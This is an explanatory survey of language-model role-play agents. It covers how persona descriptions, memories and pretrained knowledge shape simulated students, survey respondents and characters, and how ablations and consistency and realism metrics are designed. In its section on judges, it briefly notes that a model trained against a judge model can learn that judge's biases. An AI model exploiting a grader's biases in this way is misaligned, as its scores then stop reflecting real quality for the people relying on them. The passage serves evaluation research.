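# What persona descriptions, examples and stored knowledge do in language-model role-play agents

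## The parts of a role-play agent

A role-play agent is a language model that someone has prompted to speak or act as a given person, character or member of a group. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The prompt is the text that a user or designer gives it to continue. It can be as short as "You are a mathematician", an example from the survey *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Role-play is easy to confuse with personalization, which also puts a description of a person into the prompt. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by whose persona is described, which is the model's in role-play and the user's in personalization.

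Survey researchers use role-play agents as stand-in respondents. They give the model a profile and a questionnaire, which costs far less than reaching a person. The results so far are mixed at best. A Pew Research Center report by Smith (2026), *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Software developers use role-play agents as simulated users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the agent receives a goal, chats with an AI assistant, and sends a stop signal once the goal is met or the assistant can help no further.

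In teaching, agents mostly play the pupil. *EducaSim* (Mohne, Demszky and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated classroom built for the 1,300 volunteer teachers of an online programming course, who ran 254 practice sessions in two weeks. Other systems have a real student teach a simulated novice, on the theory that explaining something is a good way to learn it. Fans also talk to agents that play characters from novels, games and television. They mainly want the character to sound right, which is much easier to achieve than what a pollster needs, answers that match those of actual people.

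### Four inputs

The *persona description* is the text in the prompt that says who the agent is. It may be a few demographic facts or a long life story.

*Background memory* is a store of what the character has lived through, what she knows, and what the two parties have said so far. The simulated interviewees in *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a test environment for AI interviewers, each have 200 short first-person memories. Only 6 relate to the topic of the study, and the rest are about everyday life.

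*Few-shot memory* is a store of demonstrations, meaning examples of behaviour: a situation and how the character responded to it. ("Few-shot" is the field's word for a prompt that includes a few worked examples.)

*Pretrained knowledge* is what the model learned in training and brings to the role whatever the prompt says.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2023), in *ChatHaruhi*, an early system for playing anime and television characters, put nearly all of this into one formula:

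$$a = \operatorname{argmax}_{a'} P(a' \mid s_R, D(q,R), q, H, \Theta)$$

Here $R$ is the character and $q$ is what the user has just said. The persona description is $s_R$, $D(q,R)$ is a set of dialogues from the original script that resemble $q$, and $H$ is the conversation so far. $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The answer $a$ is the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability given all of these. Everything to the left of $\Theta$ is text that a designer can edit between turns, while $\Theta$ stays fixed.

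The formula has no separate term for facts about the character. ChatHaruhi supplies those facts through script excerpts, which show how the character talks and what happened to her. The boundary between background memory and few-shot memory therefore depends partly on how the system is designed, and deleting the excerpts from such a system would remove both the examples of her speech and the facts about her life.

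### Two meanings of "prior knowledge"

The term "prior knowledge" has two different meanings in this literature. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026), it is the part of a simulated pupil's profile where the designer writes down what the child already knows, and the designer can also delete it. In *ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026), it is what the model learned in training. *ACTOR* builds agents from 143 literary works and withholds all book titles and character names so that a model cannot simply recall the plot. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses less ambiguous terms for a similar contrast, calling memory "token-level" if it is held as text or other discrete units and "parametric" if it is held in the model's parameters.

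Editing the prompt cannot delete parametric knowledge. Withholding a character's name removes a cue, but the model's knowledge of the novel remains in its parameters. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this problem "prior-knowledge entanglement". A model cannot "unknow" a solution method, so even its imitation of a beginner shows signs of expertise. Removing the knowledge requires changing the model, as *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

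Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, told six models to answer a reading test as a typical Norwegian pupil of 10 or 11 would, and added that the pupil may not always answer correctly. The models scored between 96% and 98.5%, while real pupils in grades 4 to 6 scored 69%. The prompt did not list what the child could and could not do, so a more detailed one might help.

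Xu and colleagues studied simulated pupils whose profiles spelled out each child's knowledge, misconceptions and ways of reasoning, and found that the agents still broke them. In 130 practice conversations with teachers, knowledge beyond the profile made up 37% of the violations in a first-grade addition task, 67% in third-grade subtraction and 55% in fifth-grade science. Xu and colleagues chose conversations that each contained at least one violation, so the figures don't measure how often agents break their profiles overall. When they replayed the subtraction cases on the model that had produced them, it broke the profile again in 62% of trials with the teacher's question alone, and in 90% when the system prompt also included the earlier conversation.

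### One turn, step by step

A turn begins when a situation arrives: a tutor's question, a survey item, an event in the plot.

The system then searches its memory for records that resemble the situation. If the memory is larger than the prompt can usefully hold, the system has to select among them. ChatHaruhi, for instance, allowed 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for script excerpts and 1,200 for the conversation so far, enough for about six to ten exchanges.

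The usual way to find similar records is by *embedding*. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system does this for the new situation, $x$, and for every stored record, $d$, and compares them by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_x, \mathbf{e}_d) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_x \cdot \mathbf{e}_d}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_x \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_d \rVert}$$

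A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and a question about powers has the vector (0.6, 0.8). A stored exchange about square roots with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and one about lunch with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.6. The system ranks all the records by cosine and keeps the top few.

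Similarity therefore depends on what the vector encodes. In *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026), one simulator describes each recorded session by eight features and retrieves the three nearest sessions as examples. Mohne and colleagues score memories by age and importance as well as similarity, a scheme they take from the 2023 generative agents architecture. A standing objection, set out in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025), is that ranking by similarity alone ignores what the model already knows, so the nearest examples may add little. Some designers skip retrieval. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues put a whole interview transcript into the prompt, about 6,500 words on average.

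Next the system assembles the prompt by pasting the persona description, retrieved facts, demonstrations, the conversation so far and the new situation into a template. The template also includes instructions on how to use this material, and designers disagree about whether the model should copy from it. Li and colleagues found that chat models avoid repeating text from the prompt, so they asked the model to reuse the character's original lines when a question touched on the story. The simulated-user template in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* includes a warning against copying the supplied text.

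Finally, the model generates a response one token at a time, with each token depending on the prompt, the tokens already written and the model's parameters. EducaSim first asks the model whether the student could reasonably answer, then which type of reply to give (such as a guess, a careless slip or a short correct answer), and then to write the reply. Once the response is complete, the role-play system adds the exchange to the history and waits for the next situation.

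### A worked example: the first-year student

A role-play agent might simulate a first-year university student in a maths support class. Her persona description presents her as anxious and talkative. Her background memory specifies that she knows fractions but has not met logarithms, though the underlying model can handle logarithms easily. Her few-shot memory holds two transcripts of earlier sessions. In one, she compares 3/4 with 5/8, talking throughout and apologising twice before she gets it right. In the other, she blurts out a wrong sale price and asks whether that was a stupid answer.

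The tutor asks what *x* is if 2 to the power *x* is 10. The model can immediately answer that *x* is the base-2 logarithm of 10, about 3.32, but the simulated student should not be able to use logarithms. She could work out that 2³ is 8 and 2⁴ is 16, so *x* lies between 3 and 4. Since 10 is a quarter of the way from 8 to 16, she might answer 3¼. This is the sort of error that Yuan and colleagues ask of a simulated student, one that follows from what she can and cannot access and recurs on similar problems.

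If the designer deleted the persona description, the student would probably become less anxious and talkative, but its mathematics would stay the same. *Staying In Character* (2026) reports a similar result for fictional characters. Removing the system's personality layer lowered scores for emotional expression from 5.00 to 3.03 and for personality traits from 4.93 to 3.30, while accuracy of knowledge hardly changed. The drop might be smaller for our student, since both transcripts also show an anxious, talkative person.

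Without the background memory, nothing in the prompt rules out logarithms, so the agent would probably answer 3.32 and nervously explain how to get there. Keeping the memory makes that answer less likely but doesn't rule it out, since Xu and colleagues' simulated pupils overstep what they are supposed to know.

Deleting the transcripts should mostly affect the agent's wording. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared three prompts on real online maths tutoring: a bare instruction to act like a student, the same instruction with a personality profile, and the same instruction with one retrieved example dialogue. The profile helped most with choosing the right kind of move, such as answering or asking for help. The model's move matched the real student's in 53% of turns with the profile, 51% with the example and 50% with the bare prompt.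 The example brought the language closest to the real student's, with an average embedding similarity of 0.59, against 0.57 for the profile and 0.55 for the bare prompt. These gains are small and probably overstated, because Scarlatos and colleagues derived both the profile and the choice of example from the dialogue they wanted to predict. Even with an example, the simulated students averaged 11 words a turn, while real students averaged 4.

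The designer can change an agent's pretrained knowledge by swapping in another model, or by retraining this one until it fails at logarithms. The gap in the student's knowledge would then be real. But the same parameters also supply her English, her arithmetic and the model's idea of what an anxious student sounds like, and changing the model may alter any of these. An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures what changes, therefore gives much clearer results for the three text inputs than for pretrained knowledge.

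### Three kinds of persona

Chen and colleagues sort personas into demographic groups, known characters and specific individuals. The distinction matters when judging evidence because each kind has a different standard of correctness.

An agent that stands for a demographic group ("a retired nurse in Ohio") draws largely on statistical stereotypes the model learned in training. There is no single right answer for such an agent to give, so researchers have to compare the spread of many agents' answers with the spread among real members of the group. Each agent can be plausible on its own even when the agents' combined answers differ greatly from the real group's. The same Pew study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between groups and make some opinions look nearly universal.

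An agent playing a known character is judged against the source text, but the model may already have read that text. Li and colleagues chose the anime heroine Haruhi Suzumiya as their first character partly because ChatGPT already had some knowledge of her. They later added Li Yunlong, a television commander about whom it knew little, and their informal impression was that suitable dialogues were enough for a good imitation. Gao and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the model sees an anonymised profile, the character's past behaviour and the current scene, then picks the character's actual next action from four options. Qwen-2.5 7B, an off-the-shelf model of modest size, got 71% right, compared with 25% by chance. A model can therefore often identify a character's next action from the supplied text and general knowledge of how people behave, without being given the character's name.

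When an agent simulates a specific person, its answers can be compared with that person's own. Park and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 1,052 American adults, then asked them the test questions again two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, which is a sensible benchmark for any simulation of them. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, agents given only demographic facts matched their person on 60.4% of the social survey questions, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer. Agents given the interview and survey answers reached 72.8%.

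The first-year student is closest to a demographic persona with some invented details, though she does not fit neatly into any of the three types. There is no book or living person to check her against. An evaluator can check whether she keeps to her profile, but judging whether she is realistic requires comparing many such simulated students with a class of real ones.

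## How ablations are designed and what they measure

To find out what the first-year student's two transcripts contribute, a designer has to choose what to replace them with and what to measure afterwards, and either choice can change the answer.

### Removing and adding parts

The simplest ablation removes one part and changes nothing else. If the model, the token budget or the scoring changes at the same time, the difference in scores no longer isolates the effect of the missing part, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. The result also holds only for the configuration tested. For example, deleting the transcripts from a prompt that already describes the student as anxious and talkative shows what they add to that description, but not what they could do without it.

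Some experimenters remove parts cumulatively, first the transcripts, then the background memory, then the persona description. This takes few runs and shows how far the agent's performance declines, but the effect attributed to each part depends on the order of removal.

Stripping the prompt to a minimum leaves only a bare instruction or a few basic facts. This measures the combined effect of everything removed, but can't separate the effects of each part. It also makes the prompt much shorter. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of simulated people seeking help, deleted the personality specifications and kept the biographies identical to the byte, which cut the prompt from 6,243 characters to 1,723. A change in behaviour could come from the missing personality or from the shorter prompt.

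A shortened prompt can also accidentally include information that the longer one lacks. In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) had language models trade a simulated asset under personas with different attitudes to risk, and measured how far each trader's cash holding was from a target. The most cautious trader was supposed to keep everything in cash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed that target by an average of 90 percentage points under a long persona description, and hit it every time under a two-sentence prompt. But only the two-sentence prompt stated the target, so the result is not clear evidence against long descriptions.

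Some ablations start with the bare prompt and add one part at a time. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave models a survey question alone, then with an instruction to answer as a given group, and then with both that instruction and the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. Comparing the last two conditions shows what the examples add to the group label. Because no condition gave the examples without the label, the design can't show whether the label still had an effect once the examples were included.

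### Overlapping parts

Suppose an agent scores 50 with neither a persona description nor demonstrations, 70 with either one alone, and 72 with both. Removing either part lowers the score by 2 points, so an experimenter who only removes one part at a time will conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both lowers the score by 22 points.

The other designs distort the same four scores in their own ways. Cumulative removal assigns 2 points to whichever part goes first and 20 to the one that goes second. Adding parts one by one assigns 20 to whichever comes first and 2 to the other. Only the full set of combinations reveals the overlap, which a single number can express:

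$$72 - 70 - 70 + 50 = -18$$

If the two parts worked independently, each would add 20 points whether or not the other was present, the full agent would score 90, and this number would be zero. A negative value means that the parts' benefits overlap, and a positive value means that each part helps more when the other is present. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages a part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. Here it gives each part 11 points. These shares add up to the right total, but they don't show that either part alone gives almost the whole benefit, which is more useful to a designer who wants to save tokens. Testing every combination also requires many conditions, with 16 needed for only four parts.

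When Gao and colleagues removed long-term memory from their agents for literary characters, accuracy changed by at most half a point on two Qwen models and rose slightly on a Llama model. They suggest that the memory overlaps with the character profile, which is very plausible because the memory consists of the character's key actions and the system updates the profile from those same actions. But they only removed the two separately, so the loss from removing both is unknown. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did test a joint removal in *PersonaForge*, and it had much larger effects than removing personality, flaws or behaviour settings one at a time.

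When two components overlap, one may replace the other better than the reverse. *RecMem* (2026), a memory system for long-running agents, keeps summaries of past episodes and a list of separate facts. Removing the summaries lowered its score from 81.1 to 79.9, while removing the facts lowered it to 70.6. The facts include details that the summaries omit, so they can replace the summaries much better than the summaries can replace them. In *MemoryForge* (2026), which invents a life history for each persona, removing either the stage that generates social context or the one that generates milestones lowered the ratings for persona consistency and linguistic habits. Removing one stage at a time can't show whether the two stages contribute different information or the same information.

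### Replacing a part with something else

Deleting part of a prompt changes the prompt's length and layout as well as its content. To isolate the effect of the content, an experimenter can instead replace that part with irrelevant text of the same length.

Safder and colleagues tested why reminding a trading agent of its mandate helps. One group of agents received the mandate once, at the start. Another received it again on each of 200 trading days. A third received a legal disclaimer of similar length, about past performance and future results, at the same point in the daily prompt. The scores below are average distances from the target share of cash, so lower is better.

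| Trader | Mandate once | Disclaimer daily | Mandate daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |
| Cautious | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |
| Balanced | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |

The disclaimer made every trader slightly worse. The mandate had a much larger effect on the aggressive and cautious traders, and in opposite directions, which extra text alone could hardly cause. For the balanced trader, the mandate had a smaller effect than the disclaimer, so the mandate's content may not have mattered in that case.

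*The Quine Test* (2026) gives models written self-descriptions as prompts. It uses unrelated prose as filler, at three lengths from about 100 words to nearly 2,000 and in both a sensory and an encyclopedic style, because a single filler text might have quirks of its own. It also repeats one condition unchanged. The difference between the two runs shows how much scores vary by chance, and an ablation effect no bigger than that is little evidence of a real effect.

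Replacing content with wrong content measures something different from replacing it with irrelevant content. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests simulated users who reveal private matters only once they trust the listener. Each secret in the prompt has a label that says how much trust it requires. The ablation shuffles the secrets among the labels, which keeps the prompt exactly the same length and leaves only 10.6% of the secrets with the right label. It does not delete the labels because that would produce a prompt unlike any the model saw in training. Shuffling therefore gives the model false information about how much trust the secrets require, whereas deletion would give it none.

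Removing a component and randomizing it can give very different results. In *Staying In Character*, labels record which facts each character could know, and a score combines recalling those facts with refusing to answer questions about others. The full system scored 73.3, compared with 52.6 without the labels and 41.6 with random ones. An experimenter who tested only random labels would credit the real ones with nearly 32 points, although 11 of those come from the random labels misleading the model.

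A milder way to supply wrong content is to use facts about other personas. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) replaces a persona's biographical facts with 32 facts drawn from other personas. On the small model Qwen 3 8B, these facts produced a weaker persona effect in one set of measurements and none in another. Some of the apparent effect of a particular biography may therefore come from having any biography at all.

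An ablation can combine replacement with removal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which studies models that agree too readily with their users, includes or removes a user profile and also varies a preceding conversation of 32,000 tokens. The conversation fits the profile, fits a different person, or covers science and mathematics. The science and mathematics conversation without a profile measures the effect of length alone.

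Matching the length of prompts does not control the length of answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that personas made Qwen models write more, and longer answers have more room for unsupported claims. An apparent increase in fabrication disappeared after adjusting for answer length. The models also met task constraints less well, and this decline barely changed after the adjustment. Adjusting for length shows whether a persona does harm other than by making answers longer, but users still receive the extra fabrications in the longer answers.

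### Consistency and realism

After choosing what to change, the experimenter has to choose what to measure. Consistency measures how well the agent's behaviour matches the persona description and its own earlier behaviour, and realism measures how well it matches the behaviour of real people. An ablation can improve one and lower the other.

Suppose that 50% of real people answer A to a survey question, 30% answer B and 20% answer C. Agents with the full prompt split 70/20/10, and agents without a persona split 90/8/2. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agents' percentages and the real ones. The full-prompt agents score (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 and the agents without a persona score 0.4, so the persona halves the error. An agent that always answers A is perfectly consistent but scores 0.5. Agents that pick a new answer at random each time,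 with probabilities of 50/30/20, would score 0 on average but give the same answer twice only 38% of the time.

Stable answers can also mean that the model ignored its persona. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a person to the model as risk-seeking or risk-averse, then asks which colour of phone case that person would use. The answer shouldn't depend on their attitude to risk. But a model that ignored the description would pass this test too, so the paper also poses a business decision in which risk matters. A good simulator changes its answer only when risk is relevant to the question.

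The next table applies several measures to the survey example, with a row for agents that choose among the three answers at random.

| Agents | Split (%) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Chance that two agents differ | Match with a random real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same split as real people | 50/30/20 | 0 | 0 | 62% | 38% |
| Full prompt | 70/20/10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 46% | 43% |
| No persona | 90/8/2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 18% | 48% |
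| Always A | 100/0/0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0% | 50% |
| Random choice | 33/33/33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 67% | 33% |

### Measures of realism

Random choice beats the full-prompt agents on total variation distance, although it uses no information about anyone. It does well whenever real opinion is fairly evenly spread. Meister and colleagues found that uniform guessing scored 0.363 on their surveys, better than several of their results from models of that time. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline.

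The score also depends on how the experimenter gets a distribution out of the model. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated the percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the experimenters read off the probabilities it assigned to each answer option. Small samples also add error, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution would score 0.115 on average. The measure ignores the order of the answer options, so moving people from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as moving them to "strongly disagree".

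*Jensen-Shannon distance* compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}\,,\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of people and agents who choose answer $i$. This measure also runs from 0 to 1. It penalizes agents more than total variation does when they never give an answer that some people give, as the "always A" row shows, but random choice also beats the full-prompt agents on this measure.

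Both distances can fail to detect errors that cancel out. If two groups are equally large, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support a policy, agents that split 50/50 in each group match the overall population exactly but are off by 0.3 within each group.

*Individual-level accuracy* is the share of questions on which an agent gives the same answer as the particular person it represents. The last column of the table shows what agents score when their answers are unrelated to that person. "Always A" scores 50%, more than agents with a perfectly realistic spread of answers. Tuning agents for accuracy alone therefore tends to push them towards the most common answer, which makes the simulated population less realistic. For this reason, the accuracy of Park and colleagues' agents needs to be compared with both the score for always guessing the most common answer and how often people repeat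 their own answers.

*Diversity between agents* is how much different agents' answers vary, for instance the chance that two of them disagree. *Diversity within an agent* is how much one agent's answers vary when it faces the same question again. A hundred agents with fixed opinions can disagree with each other as often as a hundred that choose afresh each time, even though each fixed agent always gives the same answer. Turning up the model's randomness setting easily inflates either kind of diversity. Random choices vary more than real people's do, so more diversity is an improvement only up to the human level.

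### Three checks of consistency

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, defined three checks for conversations. All of them use a second language model as a judge, written $J$, which returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not:

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

$$C_{\text{line}}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t)$$

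$$C_{\text{Q\&A}}=\frac1{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(a_k,\hat a_{t,k})$$

*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of the agent's $T$ lines $r_t$ that fit its persona $P$. *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that contradict no earlier line. For *Q&A consistency*, the judge writes $K$ multiple-choice questions about the persona, and the agent answers them after each turn. The score is the share of the agent's answers $\hat a_{t,k}$ that match the correct answers $a_k$.

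Each check misses some kinds of error. The prompt-to-line judge, for example, evaluates each line without the conversation around it, so it can pass a line that continues an error it has already flagged. One persona, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. In conversation he said that he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked for a search-and-rescue charity, and then described a rescue on a cliff. The judge flagged both lines. When he next explained how he had joined the charity, the judge passed that line as a sign of his concern for the environment.

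The line-to-line judge sees the conversation but not the persona, so it has no basis for penalizing an invented life that is internally consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues found that in longer conversations with two of their models, prompt-to-line consistency fell while line-to-line consistency rose. One would expect line-to-line consistency to fall too, since a longer conversation has more earlier lines to contradict. Their explanation is that lines that depart from the persona tend to agree with one another.

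The Q&A check has the opposite weakness. The persona is still in the prompt when the agent answers, so the agent can look up the facts even if its conversation has drifted far from the persona.

A bland agent can do well on all three. Peng and Shang (2024) had already proposed a remedy in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*.

To compute their score, Peng and Shang first estimate which statements in the persona are relevant to the question. The answer should follow from the relevant statements and not contradict the others. If 2 of 20 statements are relevant, an agent that says nothing in particular would still satisfy the other 18, so they subtract 18, which leaves that agent with zero. However, an answer that contradicts a relevant statement scores no lower than one that ignores it.

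### Training on a consistency score

Abdulhai and colleagues then used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of what scores highly. Consistency rose from 0.62 to 0.98 in open-ended conversation, from 0.82 to 0.99 for simulated students and from 0.66 to 0.90 for simulated therapy patients. Ordinary fine-tuning on example dialogues did as well in open-ended conversation (0.98), but it lowered the score for simulated patients to 0.56.

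The gains are large, but they were measured with the same score, from the same judge model, that the training maximised. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings support the improvement. The result concerns consistency, not realism, because they did not compare the trained agents with real students or patients. One reason for the project was that simulated patients often recovered unrealistically after a few kind words. But a patient who can never improve is also unrealistic, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of mind. Another model rated the trained patients at only 40% for adaptivity, but without a rating from before the training, it's unclear whether the training caused this.

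### Judges and human raters

Model judges can rate thousands of lines at low cost, but they make odd mistakes. In one published example, a simulated student scored 0.8 because the judge marked one line in five as a contradiction, even though it wrote that the line fitted the persona. The judges' agreement with human raters on prompt-to-line consistency ranged from 75% in open-ended conversation to 90% in education. On Q&A consistency in open-ended conversation, agreement was 50%, about what coin flips would achieve on a yes-or-no question if the two verdicts were equally common. Human raters are also an unreliable standard, since pairs of them agreed only 71% to 75% of the time on the three kinds of conversation.

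A model trained against a judge can learn that judge's biases. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* therefore uses different sets of judge models for training and evaluation.

In a blind human-or-AI test, people read transcripts and say which come from real users. A simulator passes if they can't tell. They may also fail to tell because the transcripts are short or because they read carelessly, and almost any simulator will pass when there are few transcripts. This is a concern for Lv and colleagues' test, which used 16 transcripts per condition. Even a convincing pass shows only that each agent is believable on its own.

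A more demanding test of a simulated user is whether it is useful for its purpose. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports an experiment in which 283 people compared AI assistants, some of them trained on conversations with simulated users. When a role-playing model simulated the user, training raised the scores that judge models gave the assistant's simulated conversations, but real people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. Training with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised that to 58%. This test is slow and expensive, and it doesn't show which part of the simulator caused a poor result.

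### Paired tests and small samples

Scores vary far more across personas and questions than they do under most ablations. A *paired test* therefore runs each agent with and without the part being tested, keeping the persona, question and random seed the same, and analyses the differences in score. Safder and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, and then compares the total rank of the increases with that of the decreases. The p-value is the probability of a gap between these totals at least as large as the one observed if removing the part had no effect.

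A p-value doesn't measure how large an effect is. For that, Lv and colleagues report *Cohen's d*, the average difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, but researchers divide by either the standard deviation of the differences or that of the scores, and the choice can change d greatly. Suppose five personas score 80, 60, 70, 50 and 90 with the full prompt, and 78, 57, 69, 48 and 88 after an ablation. The average loss is 2 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of the losses (0.7) gives a d of 2.8, while dividing by that of the scores (about 16) gives 0.13.

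Although all five personas lost points in this example, an exact Wilcoxon test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, because two of the 32 possible patterns of gains and losses are this one-sided. Safder and colleagues had only five runs per trader in their disclaimer experiment, so they pooled the three traders. In the pooled test, repeating the mandate appeared to do nothing (p = 0.89), because its large effects on the aggressive and cautious traders cancelled out. The disclaimer did slight harm for all three traders, and this effect was significant (p = 0.041).

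More runs don't make up for a shortage of personas. The main experiment in *FinPersona-Bench* has 270 pairs for each measure, from 18 models, three personas and five random seeds. That is a lot of evidence about those three personas but much less about cautious traders in general, since only one of the personas is cautious. Results from a single model are equally weak evidence about other models. In a simulated crash, repeating the mandate improved Claude Haiku 4.5's loss score by 66% and worsened Qwen2.5-7B's by 59%.

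Testing many measures or settings produces false alarms. At the usual threshold of 0.05, twenty independent tests of changes that do nothing have a 64% chance of yielding at least one "significant" result. To choose how long to run their simulations, Safder and colleagues tested three models in three markets at six lengths. If there were no real effects, two or three of those 54 tests would still be expected to come out significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a significant effect in a bubble market after 50 trading days (p = 0.031), but the effect was no longer significant at 200 days (p = 0.88).

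## When persona descriptions make simulated answers more accurate

A persona prompt can control a model almost completely without making it any more like the person described. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that an assigned persona explains about 90% of the variation in the traits that models express. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that facts such as a person's age, gender and political views usually explain less than 10% of the variation in how people judge a text. This lower figure is compatible with the first because it measures how well such facts predict people's judgments, rather than how strongly a prompt controls a model.

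### Control and accuracy

Hu and Collier used ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. They used a regression to divide the variation in the ratings into a part that depends on the text, a part that depends on the recorded facts about the rater, and a remainder. Depending on the dataset, the facts accounted for 0.5% to 10.6% of the variation, the texts for up to about 70%, and the remainder for 25% to 70%. Some of the remainder may come from personality or moral beliefs, which the datasets did not record, so the low figures apply only to the facts that researchers usually collect. By contrast, demographics, attitudes and habits together explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

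Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave seven models a persona with low, moderate or high symptoms of ADHD, or no persona. Each model wrote an account of a working day and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The average score was 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one. The persona accounted for 90% of the variation in these self-reports, partly because the chosen personas were so different. The published averages and spreads suggest that this share would have been about 71% with only the moderate and high personas.

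The questionnaire also covers the kind of symptoms that the prompt describes, so a model can get the intended score by repeating what its prompt says. The agents' behaviour was less stable than their self-descriptions. Between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, the high-symptom agents' questionnaire scores hardly changed, but three judge models' ratings of the symptoms in their conversation fell by 3.5 points.

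A model that responds more strongly to personas can even be less accurate. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later training stages of the same models on US survey questions. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more to personas matched the real answers less closely. The more responsive version was always the one with more training, so something else about the training may have lowered its accuracy.

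Zhou and colleagues removed almost all of this extra error by fitting one number per model, a "temperature" that makes overconfident predictions less extreme. But a temperature can't change which of two groups a model ranks higher on a question. The models got the direction of real group differences right only 57% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time.

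### Gains from adding a persona

Hu and Collier also put the recorded facts into prompts and asked six models to predict each rater's judgement. The gains were modest. For irony, the facts explain about 9% of the variation among human ratings, but with them in the prompt, the models' predictions explained only 1 percentage point more of the variation on average. Adding the facts made GPT-4's predictions explain slightly less of the variation on three of the four datasets. Llama 2 70B, which started much lower, went from explaining 17% of the variation in one set of toxicity ratings to 40%. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of the facts, but no model can use a person's age to predict judgements that are unrelated to age.

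Personas helped more when the facts in them correlated more closely with people's real answers. On a set of survey questions, the models' accuracy with personas rose roughly in line with that correlation. The best 70-billion-parameter model captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Hu and Collier therefore suggest running such a regression on a small human sample first to forecast how well a simulation could do.

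### Questions on which people disagree

How much people disagree also affects how much a persona helps. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues tested this in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), using four surveys: the General Social Surveys of the United States and Germany, and the American and German parts of the World Values Survey. Each survey had between 1,528 and 5,246 respondents.

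From each survey they picked the ten questions with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, half of each kind with ordered answers and half without. For questions with unordered answers they measured disagreement by entropy, scaled so that 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means that people spread evenly over the options. Entropy ignores the order of the options, so for scales such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" they used a measure called *dissention*:

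$$\mathrm{Dis}(X)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2\left(1-\frac{|X_i-\mu|}{d}\right)$$

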